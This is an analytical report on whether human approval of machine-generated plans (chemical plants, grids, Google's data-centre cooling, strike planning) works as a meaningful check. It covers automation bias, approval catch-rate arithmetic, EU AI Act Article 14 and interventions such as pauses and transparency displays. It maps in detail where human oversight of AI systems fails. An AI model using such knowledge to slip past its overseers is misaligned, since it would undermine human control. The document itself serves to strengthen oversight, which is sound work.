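Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants with an AI adviser preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full, and several did not notice its suggestions straight away.

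Some participants tried to follow both the AI's advice and the written procedure, which overlapped. When the two seemed to conflict, these participants stopped using the AI. They may have rejected sound advice only because the procedure worded it differently. A grid operator might also reject sound advice if the software and the control-room manual use different names for the same substation.

Participants were supposed to press a button to accept each suggestion but often forgot. Some followed the advice but skipped crucial steps, and did not solve the problem. A log of button presses would therefore be a poor record of approval, because somebody could follow a suggestion without pressing the button, or press it and then do something else.

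During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to. If operators can't ignore other alarms when a supervisor orders them to, they probably won't do so when a machine adviser recommends it.

Experience may affect whether people choose the AI adviser or the written procedures. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six people who had the adviser, and those more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the procedures. One of them ignored the AI, failed, and still gave it a higher trust score than a participant who had used it. With so few people, this is only a hint, but it shows that a trust questionnaire can be a poor guide to whether someone will follow advice.

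### Did anyone test wrong advice?

These experiments can't show how often operators catch bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the adviser's suggested values as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as an error. By that measure, an operator who rightly rejected a dangerous setting would have scored worse than one who accepted it.

Even without planted errors, the adviser could briefly be wrong. When the main nitrogen supply failed, it first attributed the problem to the control valve, then changed its diagnosis ten seconds later because the flow was still too low. In the cooling scenario, it first suggested a manual adjustment that didn't work, then advised calling the supervisor. These were reasonable first guesses, and the researchers did not use them to measure whether anyone objected. They could have measured this by having the adviser recommend a nitrogen flow of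 2 cubic metres an hour when the tank needed at least 4, and counting how many people set it.

Studies of nuclear control rooms have mostly tested whether advice helps. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Abbas and colleagues also describe Kang and Lee's tests of a system for the first minutes of an emergency, which reduced the number of tasks by 95%. Neither figure measures how often operators catch wrong advice. Removing that many tasks could also remove many of an operator's chances to notice that the system's diagnosis is wrong.

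Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested wrong advice in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, though in a general process-control simulation rather than a nuclear one. Twenty-four people used software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. After a series of correct diagnoses, it gave a false one. Participants checked less information than they needed to verify the advice, and those who followed the false diagnosis had tended to check least. But some people who checked too little still avoided the error. Records of how much operators check would therefore give an organisation a useful warning sign, but would not measure how often operators catch wrong advice.

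### Grid operators with several plans

Grid operators preparing for tomorrow's overload have more time than operators facing a flood of alarms. GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead for ways to prevent overloads. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it shows operators evidence for and against a range of plans, an approach called evaluative AI, instead of giving them a single recommendation to accept or reject.

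The software produces the range using quality-diversity multi-objective optimisation. "Multi-objective" means that it scores each plan on several measures without combining them into one score. In the invented example from the start, Plan A lowers the line's load to 98% with one operation, and Plan C lowers it to 80% with six. Neither is better on both measures, so both are worth showing. A fourth plan that reached 90% with seven operations would be worse than Plan C on both, so the software could drop it.

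"Quality-diversity" means the software looks for good plans of different kinds. It might keep the best plan that uses one substation, the best that uses two, and the best that uses three or more. Otherwise, the list could fill with versions of Plan C that differ by one breaker.

Operators can check much of a proposed plan. They already use forecasts and simulation tools to explore remedies by hand, so they can simulate the plan and see which lines would carry the extra power. They know how many operations the crew on shift can manage. If they have several hours, they can also wait for a newer forecast and check the plan again. But their simulation won't reveal a mistake in data that it shares with the planning software.

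Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this design makes use of operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. It may well do so, but that would have to be checked against the operators' choices. If they nearly always chose the first plan on the list, the menu would work like a single recommendation. A grid company could test for this by randomizing the order of the plans. If operators chose Plan A 80% of the time when it was listed first but 30% of the time when it was listed third, its position on the screen would be influencing them more than the evidence beside it.

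### From advice to control in Google's data centres

When operators can't follow advice precisely enough during an alarm flood, Abbas and colleagues suggest that either the software can take over or people can handle the problem without it. Google has let software control cooling in some data centres, where mistakes are usually less dangerous than in a chemical plant.

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage, the system recommended settings for equipment such as pumps and cooling towers, and operators vetted and implemented them. The operators reported that this took too much effort and supervision.

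By 2018, the software was making the changes itself. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that should use the least energy while meeting safety limits. The data centre's control system then checked the chosen actions against limits that the operators had set. Nobody had to review each change, but operators could leave AI control at any time, which resembles approval by exception.

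Checking every change would have been dull and slow. The system produced a set of actions every five minutes, or 288 a day, so spending one minute on each would have taken almost five hours. Many changes would also have been small and easy to reverse. Google reported that average energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months, as the system gathered more data. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many bad actions the checks stopped.

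The case for doing the same in a chemical plant is weaker, because operators may not have time to undo a bad setting once a reactor has started to run away. In a data centre, a badly chosen pump speed might waste electricity or warm some servers, but the operators can restore the old setting.

### When another system can stop the process

Many hazardous plants have a separate system that shuts down part of the process if a pressure, temperature or level reaches a dangerous value. It needs no approval from the operator or the planning software. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety instrumented systems, divides them into levels by how often they may fail when needed. A level 1 system may fail less than one time in ten, and a level 2 system less than one time in 100.

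An independent shutdown system greatly reduces how much depends on the operator's approval. Suppose 20 of an adviser's 1,000 recommendations would burst a vessel if nothing stopped them. An operator who catches 60% of these rejects 12 and lets eight through, so with no other protection, approval prevents 12 accidents. If a shutdown system is added that fails only once in 100 times, the eight mistakes cause an average of 0.08 accidents, compared with 0.2 if the operator approved everything. Approval then prevents about one accident in every 8,000 recommendations.

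The operator still prevents 12 shutdowns, which can be expensive. Amazu and colleagues ranked a shutdown as the second-worst outcome in their simulated plant, just behind an imploding tank or an overheated reactor. In a real plant, some of those failures would have cost money, but the safety equipment would have worked.

When engineers estimate the risk of an accident, they commonly assume that a trained operator's response to an alarm reduces it by a factor of ten at most, which corresponds to a catch rate of 90%. A 60% catch rate reduces the risk by a factor of only 2.5.

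A shutdown system protects only against the dangers it can detect. If two of the 20 bad recommendations would release a toxic gas that no shutdown system monitors, the operator approves an average of 0.8 of them. The other 18 cause about 0.07 accidents on average, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from those two. An operator with little time should first check for dangers that no other safeguard would stop.

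The protection also has to be independent of the adviser. If the adviser and the shutdown system read the same faulty pressure sensor, one wrong reading can make both fail. An adviser could also recommend bypassing a shutdown system for maintenance, and an operator who approved that would remove the protection that made other mistakes less serious.

Power grids also have independent protection, but disconnecting one overloaded line can overload others. A grid operator's approval therefore matters more than a chemical operator's does when stopping the plant is enough to make it safe. A strike planner usually has no comparable protection between approval and impact, except the chance to call off the attack in time.

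### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount of it should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

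- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters in a control room, where an operator might formally be free to reject a plan but need a manager's permission in practice.

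The Act is one of the few laws that name a psychological bias, automation bias, and it singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias, and it sets no minimum catch rate or review time. Participants in the formaldehyde plant who had the adviser rated their own awareness as highly as those who didn't, so operators may believe they are meeting this requirement when they aren't.

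The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and in critical digital infrastructure. Whether a grid-planning tool is a safety component depends on what it does and what would happen if it failed. The list doesn't name chemical plants, but an AI system used as a safety part of pressure equipment, for example, can fall under the rules for products. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 doesn't cover the strike planner.

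None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

When the requirements do apply, the stop button may be the easiest to meet and the least useful in an upset. Pressing it would stop the machine's advice, but the reactor would keep heating up, and the operator would have to control it by hand, possibly with an outdated understanding of the plant.

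## When does approval stop being a meaningful check?

An operator with a stop button and an officer who must sign off on a strike can both formally refuse a machine's plan. Their approval is a meaningful check only if they would refuse enough bad plans to outweigh the delay and the good plans they reject by mistake. An approval process can fail to meet this standard for years without anyone noticing, because most plans are sound and people keep approving them.

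Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and intend to reduce the risk. These conditions are abstract, which would make them hard to use when inspecting a control room. The six conditions in the table are similar, but an organisation can test them. They include feedback, because an approver makes hundreds of decisions and needs to learn from the earlier ones.

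| Condition | Sign that it has failed | Way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for the check | Approvers spend less time per plan when more plans arrive, and no longer on complicated plans than on simple ones | Time spent on each plan, and age of the oldest plan in the queue |
| Evidence independent of the machine | Approvers open only what the planning software supplies | Share of approvals in which someone consulted a source with separate data |
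| Competence to spot the fault | Approvers miss planted faults even without a deadline | Catch rate on planted faults, with ample time and evidence |
| A workable alternative to yes | Rejections stop as the deadline approaches, or rejected plans come back unchanged | Time needed to replace a rejected plan, compared with the time left |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Approvers privately doubt plans that they officially approve | Gap between confidential judgments and official decisions |
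| Feedback on past approvals | Approvers can't estimate how many bad plans they have passed | Share of approved plans whose results reach the person who approved them |

Approval can still help when one condition fails. A strike planner with no independent evidence can notice that a plan needs three tankers when the squadron has two. But several moderate weaknesses together can let most faults through. Suppose an approver has time to check 80% of plans, the evidence would reveal 70% of the faults, the approver recognises 80% of those, and feels free to reject the plan in 90% of those cases. If these figures are independent, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%. If fear of blame cuts the last figure to 50%, the catch rate falls to 22%, and giving the approver time to check every plan would raise it only to 28%.

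### Whether there is enough time

Approvers can keep up only if

plans per hour × minutes per check ≤ number of approvers × 60.

In DASH-2, software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds. If we assume that checking a plan takes one minute, one approver needs ten minutes to check all ten, about 75 times as long as the software took to write them. A new set every ten minutes would keep that approver constantly busy. A set every five minutes would require two approvers, and software that wrote plans continuously would require about 75.

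An organisation needs some spare approval capacity because plans don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly a minute, queueing theory gives an average wait of 30 seconds when a single approver is busy half the time. The wait rises to two minutes when the approver is busy 80% of the time, and to four and a half minutes at 90%. That could be too long for a plan that has to start at once.

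If 80 plans an hour reach an approver who can properly check 60, either the queue grows by 20 plans an hour or the approver spends 45 seconds on each plan instead of 60. The second outcome is harder to notice because the queue looks normal. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

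Naito states the capacity condition more generally, as a hypothesis he has not fitted to data from real institutions. He is most concerned with growth. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. His argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. A grid company has less excuse for overloading an operator, because it can control how many plans its software sends.

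AI systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. An organisation that estimated its staffing from accuracy alone could be wrong by about a third.

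### Finding out why approvers miss faults

A low catch rate does not show which condition has failed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests a comparison that would help. Evaluators first study past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answer, then measure how many of the same faults reviewers catch at their normal workload.

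An organisation could take this further with planted faults. Suppose approvers catch 45% of them in normal work, 65% with unlimited time, and 90% when they also receive records that the planning software doesn't use. Lack of time would then account for about 20 percentage points of the missed faults, and lack of independent evidence for about 25. The remaining 10% go unrecognised even with the evidence in front of the approvers, so the approvers who miss them probably need training.

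Asking approvers how confident they are would be easier but much less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A strike planner could make the same mistake by confirming that every plan has enough aircraft and fuel. That check would feel thorough but miss the DASH-2 fault of sending an infrared weapon into cloud, which only a weather forecast would reveal.

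Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct completed work, including what evidence the AI agents used and where somebody could have stepped in. A grid company could ask an operator to look away from the screen and explain what an approved plan does and what would make it fail. An operator who can't answer probably didn't check the plan properly, but this test is better at finding bad reviews than at confirming good ones, because someone who read only the summary may still be able to answer.

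### Whether the approver can really say no

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that by default ignores what the person does.

A working reject button can also become a pseudo-option as a deadline approaches. In the invented grid example, Plan C takes forty minutes and has to be complete by six. Suppose the software needs five minutes to produce another plan of the same length, and the operator needs ten minutes to check it. If the operator rejects Plan C after 5:05, the replacement will not be finished by six. At 5:15, there is still time to carry out Plan C, but rejecting it will leave a line overloaded at six unless the control room has a quicker fallback.

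Penalties for refusing can prevent rejections just as effectively. Few organisations would openly punish an approver for refusing a plan, but many make refusing more work than approving. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff can override an algorithm. He thinks the practice deserves evaluation, and it may well prevent careless overrides.

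To measure the pressure to approve, an organisation could ask approvers for a confidential judgment before the official decision. If they privately consider 8% of plans bad but reject only 3%, at least five plans in every hundred go ahead against the approver's judgment. More training in finding faults would not prevent those approvals. The judgments have to be truly confidential, or approvers will give their official answer both times.

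### What approvers learn about past plans

When approvers are overloaded, the number of bad plans they catch can stay steady even as they miss more. Suppose 1,000 plans arrive each month, 5% of them are bad, and approvers catch 60% of the bad ones. They catch 30 and miss 20. If the number of plans doubles, the share of bad plans stays the same, and the catch rate falls to 30%, they still catch 30 but miss 70. Managers who count only the bad plans caught would see no change. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors increase with volume.

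To find bad plans that approvers missed, somebody has to re-examine approved plans, preferably a random sample. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if an audit of 100 approved plans finds nothing wrong, up to about 3% of all approved plans could still be bad.

An audit also requires records of what the machine contributed. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If so, the people who approved those strikes cannot find out whether they relied on a machine's mistake.

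### When approval costs more than it saves

Approvers may have enough time and still do more harm than good. For the organisation as a whole, approval pays only if

*p* × catch rate × loss avoided > (1 − *p*) × false rejection rate × value of a good plan + cost of delay,

where *p* is the share of plans that are bad. The left side is the average saving per plan from stopping bad plans. The right side is the average cost of rejecting good plans, plus the cost of making every plan wait. "Loss avoided" means how much worse the bad plan would have been than whatever replaces it.

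Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of plans are bad and stopping one avoids a loss of 100. Approvers also reject 10% of good plans, each worth 10, and the delay loses another 0.4 per plan. Approval therefore loses 0.95 × 0.10 × 10 + 0.4 = 1.35 per plan. If approvers catch 30% of bad plans, approval saves 0.05 × 0.30 × 100 = 1.5 per plan, so it is worthwhile. If they catch only 20%, it saves 1.0, and the organisation would do better without it. Approval breaks even when approvers catch 27% of bad plans.

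The catch rate needed rises as the machine improves, because there are fewer bad plans to stop and more good ones to reject:

| Share of plans that are bad | Cost of approval per plan | Saving if approvers caught every bad plan | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.35 | 5 | 27% |
| 2% | 1.38 | 2 | 69% |
| 1% | 1.39 | 1 | Impossible |

In the bottom row, even catching every bad plan would not make up for the delay and the good plans lost. But the result also depends on the stakes, so a machine's reliability alone is not enough reason to drop approval. If stopping a bad plan avoided a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, catching 14% of bad plans would be enough in the bottom row. A grid company might reasonably stop requiring approval for small, reversible switching changes but still require it for plans that could black out a hospital.

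Time pressure can turn a worthwhile check into a wasteful one. Suppose a single approver receives 100 plans an hour and has a catch rate of 0.30 with a minute per plan but 0.20 with 36 seconds. With the 5% figures above, checking 60 plans for a minute each and letting the other 40 through unchecked gains 0.15 per checked plan, or 9 an hour. If the organisation requires the approver to check all 100, it loses 0.35 per plan, or 35 an hour, which is worse than having no approval at all.

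### What an approval rate shows

Critics often point to a very high approval rate as proof that people are rubber-stamping a machine's output. The rate alone can't prove this, because it depends on three unknown quantities:

rejection rate = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false rejection rate.

Each approver in the next table accepts 98% of 1,000 plans.

| Approver | Bad plans submitted | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Catch rate |
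|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects one plan in fifty at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 2% |
| Catches only the obvious faults of a poor machine | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

A lower approval rate doesn't show that approvers are checking plans carefully. According to Green, European and British data-protection bodies have warned that an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. An approver could satisfy that standard by rejecting one plan in ten at random, which would stop, on average, 10% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. Green objects to the standard because people who override algorithms usually make the result worse. He thinks an agency whose algorithm needs many overrides should improve it or stop using it.

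An approval rate becomes useful when there is an independent estimate of how many plans are bad. If a separate test shows that 10% are bad and approvers accept 98%, they catch at most a fifth of the bad ones. Comparing the rate before and during a known fault can also help. If the planning software runs on a corrupted database for a week and approvers still accept 98% of its plans, they probably aren't checking anything the database affects.

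### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, such as those US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rely on people to provide oversight that most research suggests they can't provide.

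Even token human involvement can be enough to avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions. Giving people discretion to override an algorithm helps only if they use it well. London police overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges had the opposite problem and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. The documents that call for meaningful involvement don't define it. They suggest explaining the algorithm's output to the person in charge, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

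Green's second objection is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

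Green's evidence applies only partly to machine-made plans. Much of it concerns predictions about people, which officials usually can't test quickly. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, but judging a plan can be easier than making one. A strike planner can count the tankers that a course of action needs much faster than they could draw up the refuelling schedule. Sterz and colleagues also describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators found a machine's errors. Green also mentions staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

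The research supports Green's view that agencies should assume human oversight is ineffective until experiments show otherwise, though it doesn't show that approval never works. Green wants agencies to run those experiments before they adopt an algorithm. By that standard, neither the published DASH results nor the formaldehyde-plant experiments would justify relying on approvers, because neither reports how often approvers caught errors.

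Green also objects that some uses of an algorithm may be unjust however accurate it is, and he expects good oversight to make those uses harder to challenge. This objection would hold even if approvers caught every faulty plan, because someone who reviews individual plans isn't in a position to decide whether the organisation should be making such plans at all.

### Operators who absorb the blame

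Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

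Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed. Elish adds that they lacked the authority to correct the problem. Newspapers soon blamed the accident on human error.

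Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the aircraft stalled. Once the wings' angle to the airflow became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

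Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot is left to blame. A contract for planning software could have the same effect if it stated that the software only recommends plans and the approver is responsible for every one. The approver would then be blamed for any bad plan they approved, even if they had only 20 seconds to review it.

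Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The public learned of them almost two years after the first, by which time months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the cause.

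Some operators also deserve part of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her and its automatic braking was disabled, but the safety driver may have been watching a video on her phone. One way to judge an approver more fairly is to give ten other competent approvers the same plan, time and evidence. If nine of them also miss the fault, disciplining the first approver will do little to prevent the next accident, but if nine catch it, the first approver's mistake is harder to excuse.

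### What approval may still provide

Approval may be worth keeping even when it catches few of the bad plans. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does. A named approver can at least explain what they saw and why they accepted the plan. But Sterz and colleagues regard power, knowledge and self-control as the basis of moral responsibility, so it would be hard to justify blaming an approver who lacked them. The approver's explanation can still help investigators find out who set the time limit or chose what the approver could see, provided the organisation records how long the review took and which evidence was on the screen.

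Approval may also deter carelessness earlier in the process. Staff who update the grid database, or a company that sells planning software, may take more care if they expect someone to find their mistakes. In the value example, approval was not worthwhile at a catch rate of 0.20. If the prospect of review also reduced the share of bad plans from 5% to 4%, that would save another 1.0 per plan. The total saving would then be 1.8, more than the cost of 1.36, so approval would be worthwhile. The experiments with pilots, pathologists and control-room volunteers did not test for deterrence, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would probably fade once people noticed that approvers rarely found anything.

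Finally, waiting for approval allows time for new information to arrive, such as a phone call about a sticking breaker. If such news would cancel one plan in a hundred during a ten-minute wait, and carrying out each of those plans would cause a loss of 100, the pause saves an average of 1.0 per plan, compared with a loss of 0.4 from the delay. The news has to reach someone who can still stop the plan. An organisation that mainly wants the pause could use a ten-minute timer and a phone line to the control room, without losing the good plans that approvers reject.

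## Which changes make approval a better check?

A wait of a few seconds may make an approver think before accepting the machine's plan, but only a longer wait, such as ten minutes, gives new information time to arrive. Other changes make faults easier to see, remove bad plans before anyone reviews them, or give each approver fewer plans. None of these changes restores all six conditions for a meaningful check, so an organisation needs to know why its approvers miss faults before choosing among them.

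### Pauses and deciding first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before following advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines these three versions and compares them with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

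| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Wait, decide first or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People rejected 52% of wrong suggestions, up from 36%. But those who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people with no AI. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

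The extra caution also made people less accurate when the AI was right, which it was on three quarters of the questions. The table implies that on those questions, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with the three slower versions. If grid operators reacted in the same way and 50 of 1,000 plans were bad, they would catch eight more bad plans but reject about 48 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if approving a bad plan does at least about six times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

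Participants rated the slower versions as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its software based on approvers' preferences might therefore remove the pause.

At 60 plans an hour, a 30-second pause before each plan also takes up half of the approver's time. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried pausing only when people trusted the AI most. They had good reason to expect this to help, because doctors in their research accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less.

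In the test of pauses, lay people answered each of 30 science questions first alone and then with the AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the next piece of advice before giving a final answer. The pause reduced over-reliance at those moments and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before the advice did not help.

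This method would be harder to use in a control room. Operators would have to rate their trust honestly after every plan, and the researchers could not predict the ratings well from people's behaviour. Operators also rarely learn whether a plan was right, so their trust would depend less on the machine's record.

Both experiments used questions with one short answer. Approvers can't draw up a whole plan before seeing the machine's, but they could spend a minute writing down what an acceptable plan must do. The grid operator might note the highest acceptable load, the breakers that are out of service, and the towns that need two supplies. The operator would then have expectations that a bad plan could contradict. This shorter version of deciding first is only a proposal, and no pause helps much if the approver has no evidence to think about.

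### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Earlier experiments often found that explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) suggests that those explanations hadn't saved people any work. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem alone, people have no new reason to check.

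In one maze experiment, an AI recommended one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the recommended exit, and others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. People could solve a small maze themselves with little effort, but in a large one, following a highlighted line was much easier than searching for the way out. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce these errors, probably because people had to trace each word on the maze. In another of the experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

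These results fit the earlier stopping rule, because a clear explanation makes a check easier and a larger reward makes it more worthwhile. In the example with one flawed plan in ten, cutting the effort of a check from 3 to 1 would raise the catch rate from 50% to 87.5%, assuming the easier checks are just as good at finding flaws. The experiments also provide some evidence that people who check too little do so partly to save effort.

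A switching plan could be shown as a network diagram with the load on each line after every step, which would be the equivalent of a highlighted path. A paragraph describing the same steps would be closer to the written directions. For a strike plan, the display could put the cloud forecast beside each infrared weapon so that the planner would not have to look it up.

The wall was always visible in the maze explanations, an advantage that real explanations may lack. If the grid database has the wrong position for a switch, a diagram based on it can show power flowing along a route that doesn't exist. The operator would see a clear path and approve the plan with more confidence.

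An explanation can also argue against the machine's advice. Srinivasan and Thomason had a language model write one or two reasons why each recommendation might be wrong, and showed them when a person's trust was above 8. They tested this with lay people and with doctors diagnosing written cases, with about 20 doctors in each condition. At those moments, the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. Showing the counter-arguments every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

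### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

Human-factors researchers call a display "transparent" when it shows what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested transparency on a task similar to plan approval. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and the software recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative for each mission. The software was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

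Participants performed better as the display revealed more. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had suggested they would. But the software gave three wrong answers in every eight missions, so participants had far more reason to look for faults than an operator whose software is nearly always right.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 transparency experiments and found a generally positive effect. In one experiment, greater transparency led people to accept more of a machine's right proposals and reject more of its wrong ones. This is better than making people more suspicious, which would lead them to reject more of the right proposals too.

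Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. The best evidence from professionals comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear simulators. In the first two, new displays showed what automatic controllers were doing, partly by marking their activity beside the equipment. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews noticed more problems in the plant, responded faster and found the work less complex.

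In the third experiment, software ran procedures for the whole plant and separate displays showed what it was doing. The crews gained no clear benefit, and they noticed fewer problems and verified less information. The displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, as the assistant did in CAE's trial, but the automation also did much more of the work, so the displays may not have been the cause. A report by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, warns that too much transparency information may overwhelm an operator.

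A designer could start by adding information to the screens that approvers already use. For example, a crew's note about a sticking breaker would be more useful beside that breaker on the network diagram than on another page.

### Software that tests a plan first

A computer can check every pair of steps in a plan for conflicts faster than a person can read the plan. To do this, it needs a list of what must be true before each action starts and what will be true afterwards.

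*RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta et al., 2020) presents a tool for fire chiefs that uses descriptions of what each step requires and changes. For example, sending an ambulance to a fire requires an available ambulance at the hospital and a connecting road. Afterward, the ambulance is at the fire instead of the hospital. The software can work through the plan in order, updating the situation after each step, and stop at any step whose requirements aren't met, such as a later one that needs the same ambulance at the hospital. It would also find two aircraft that need the same tanker at the same time.

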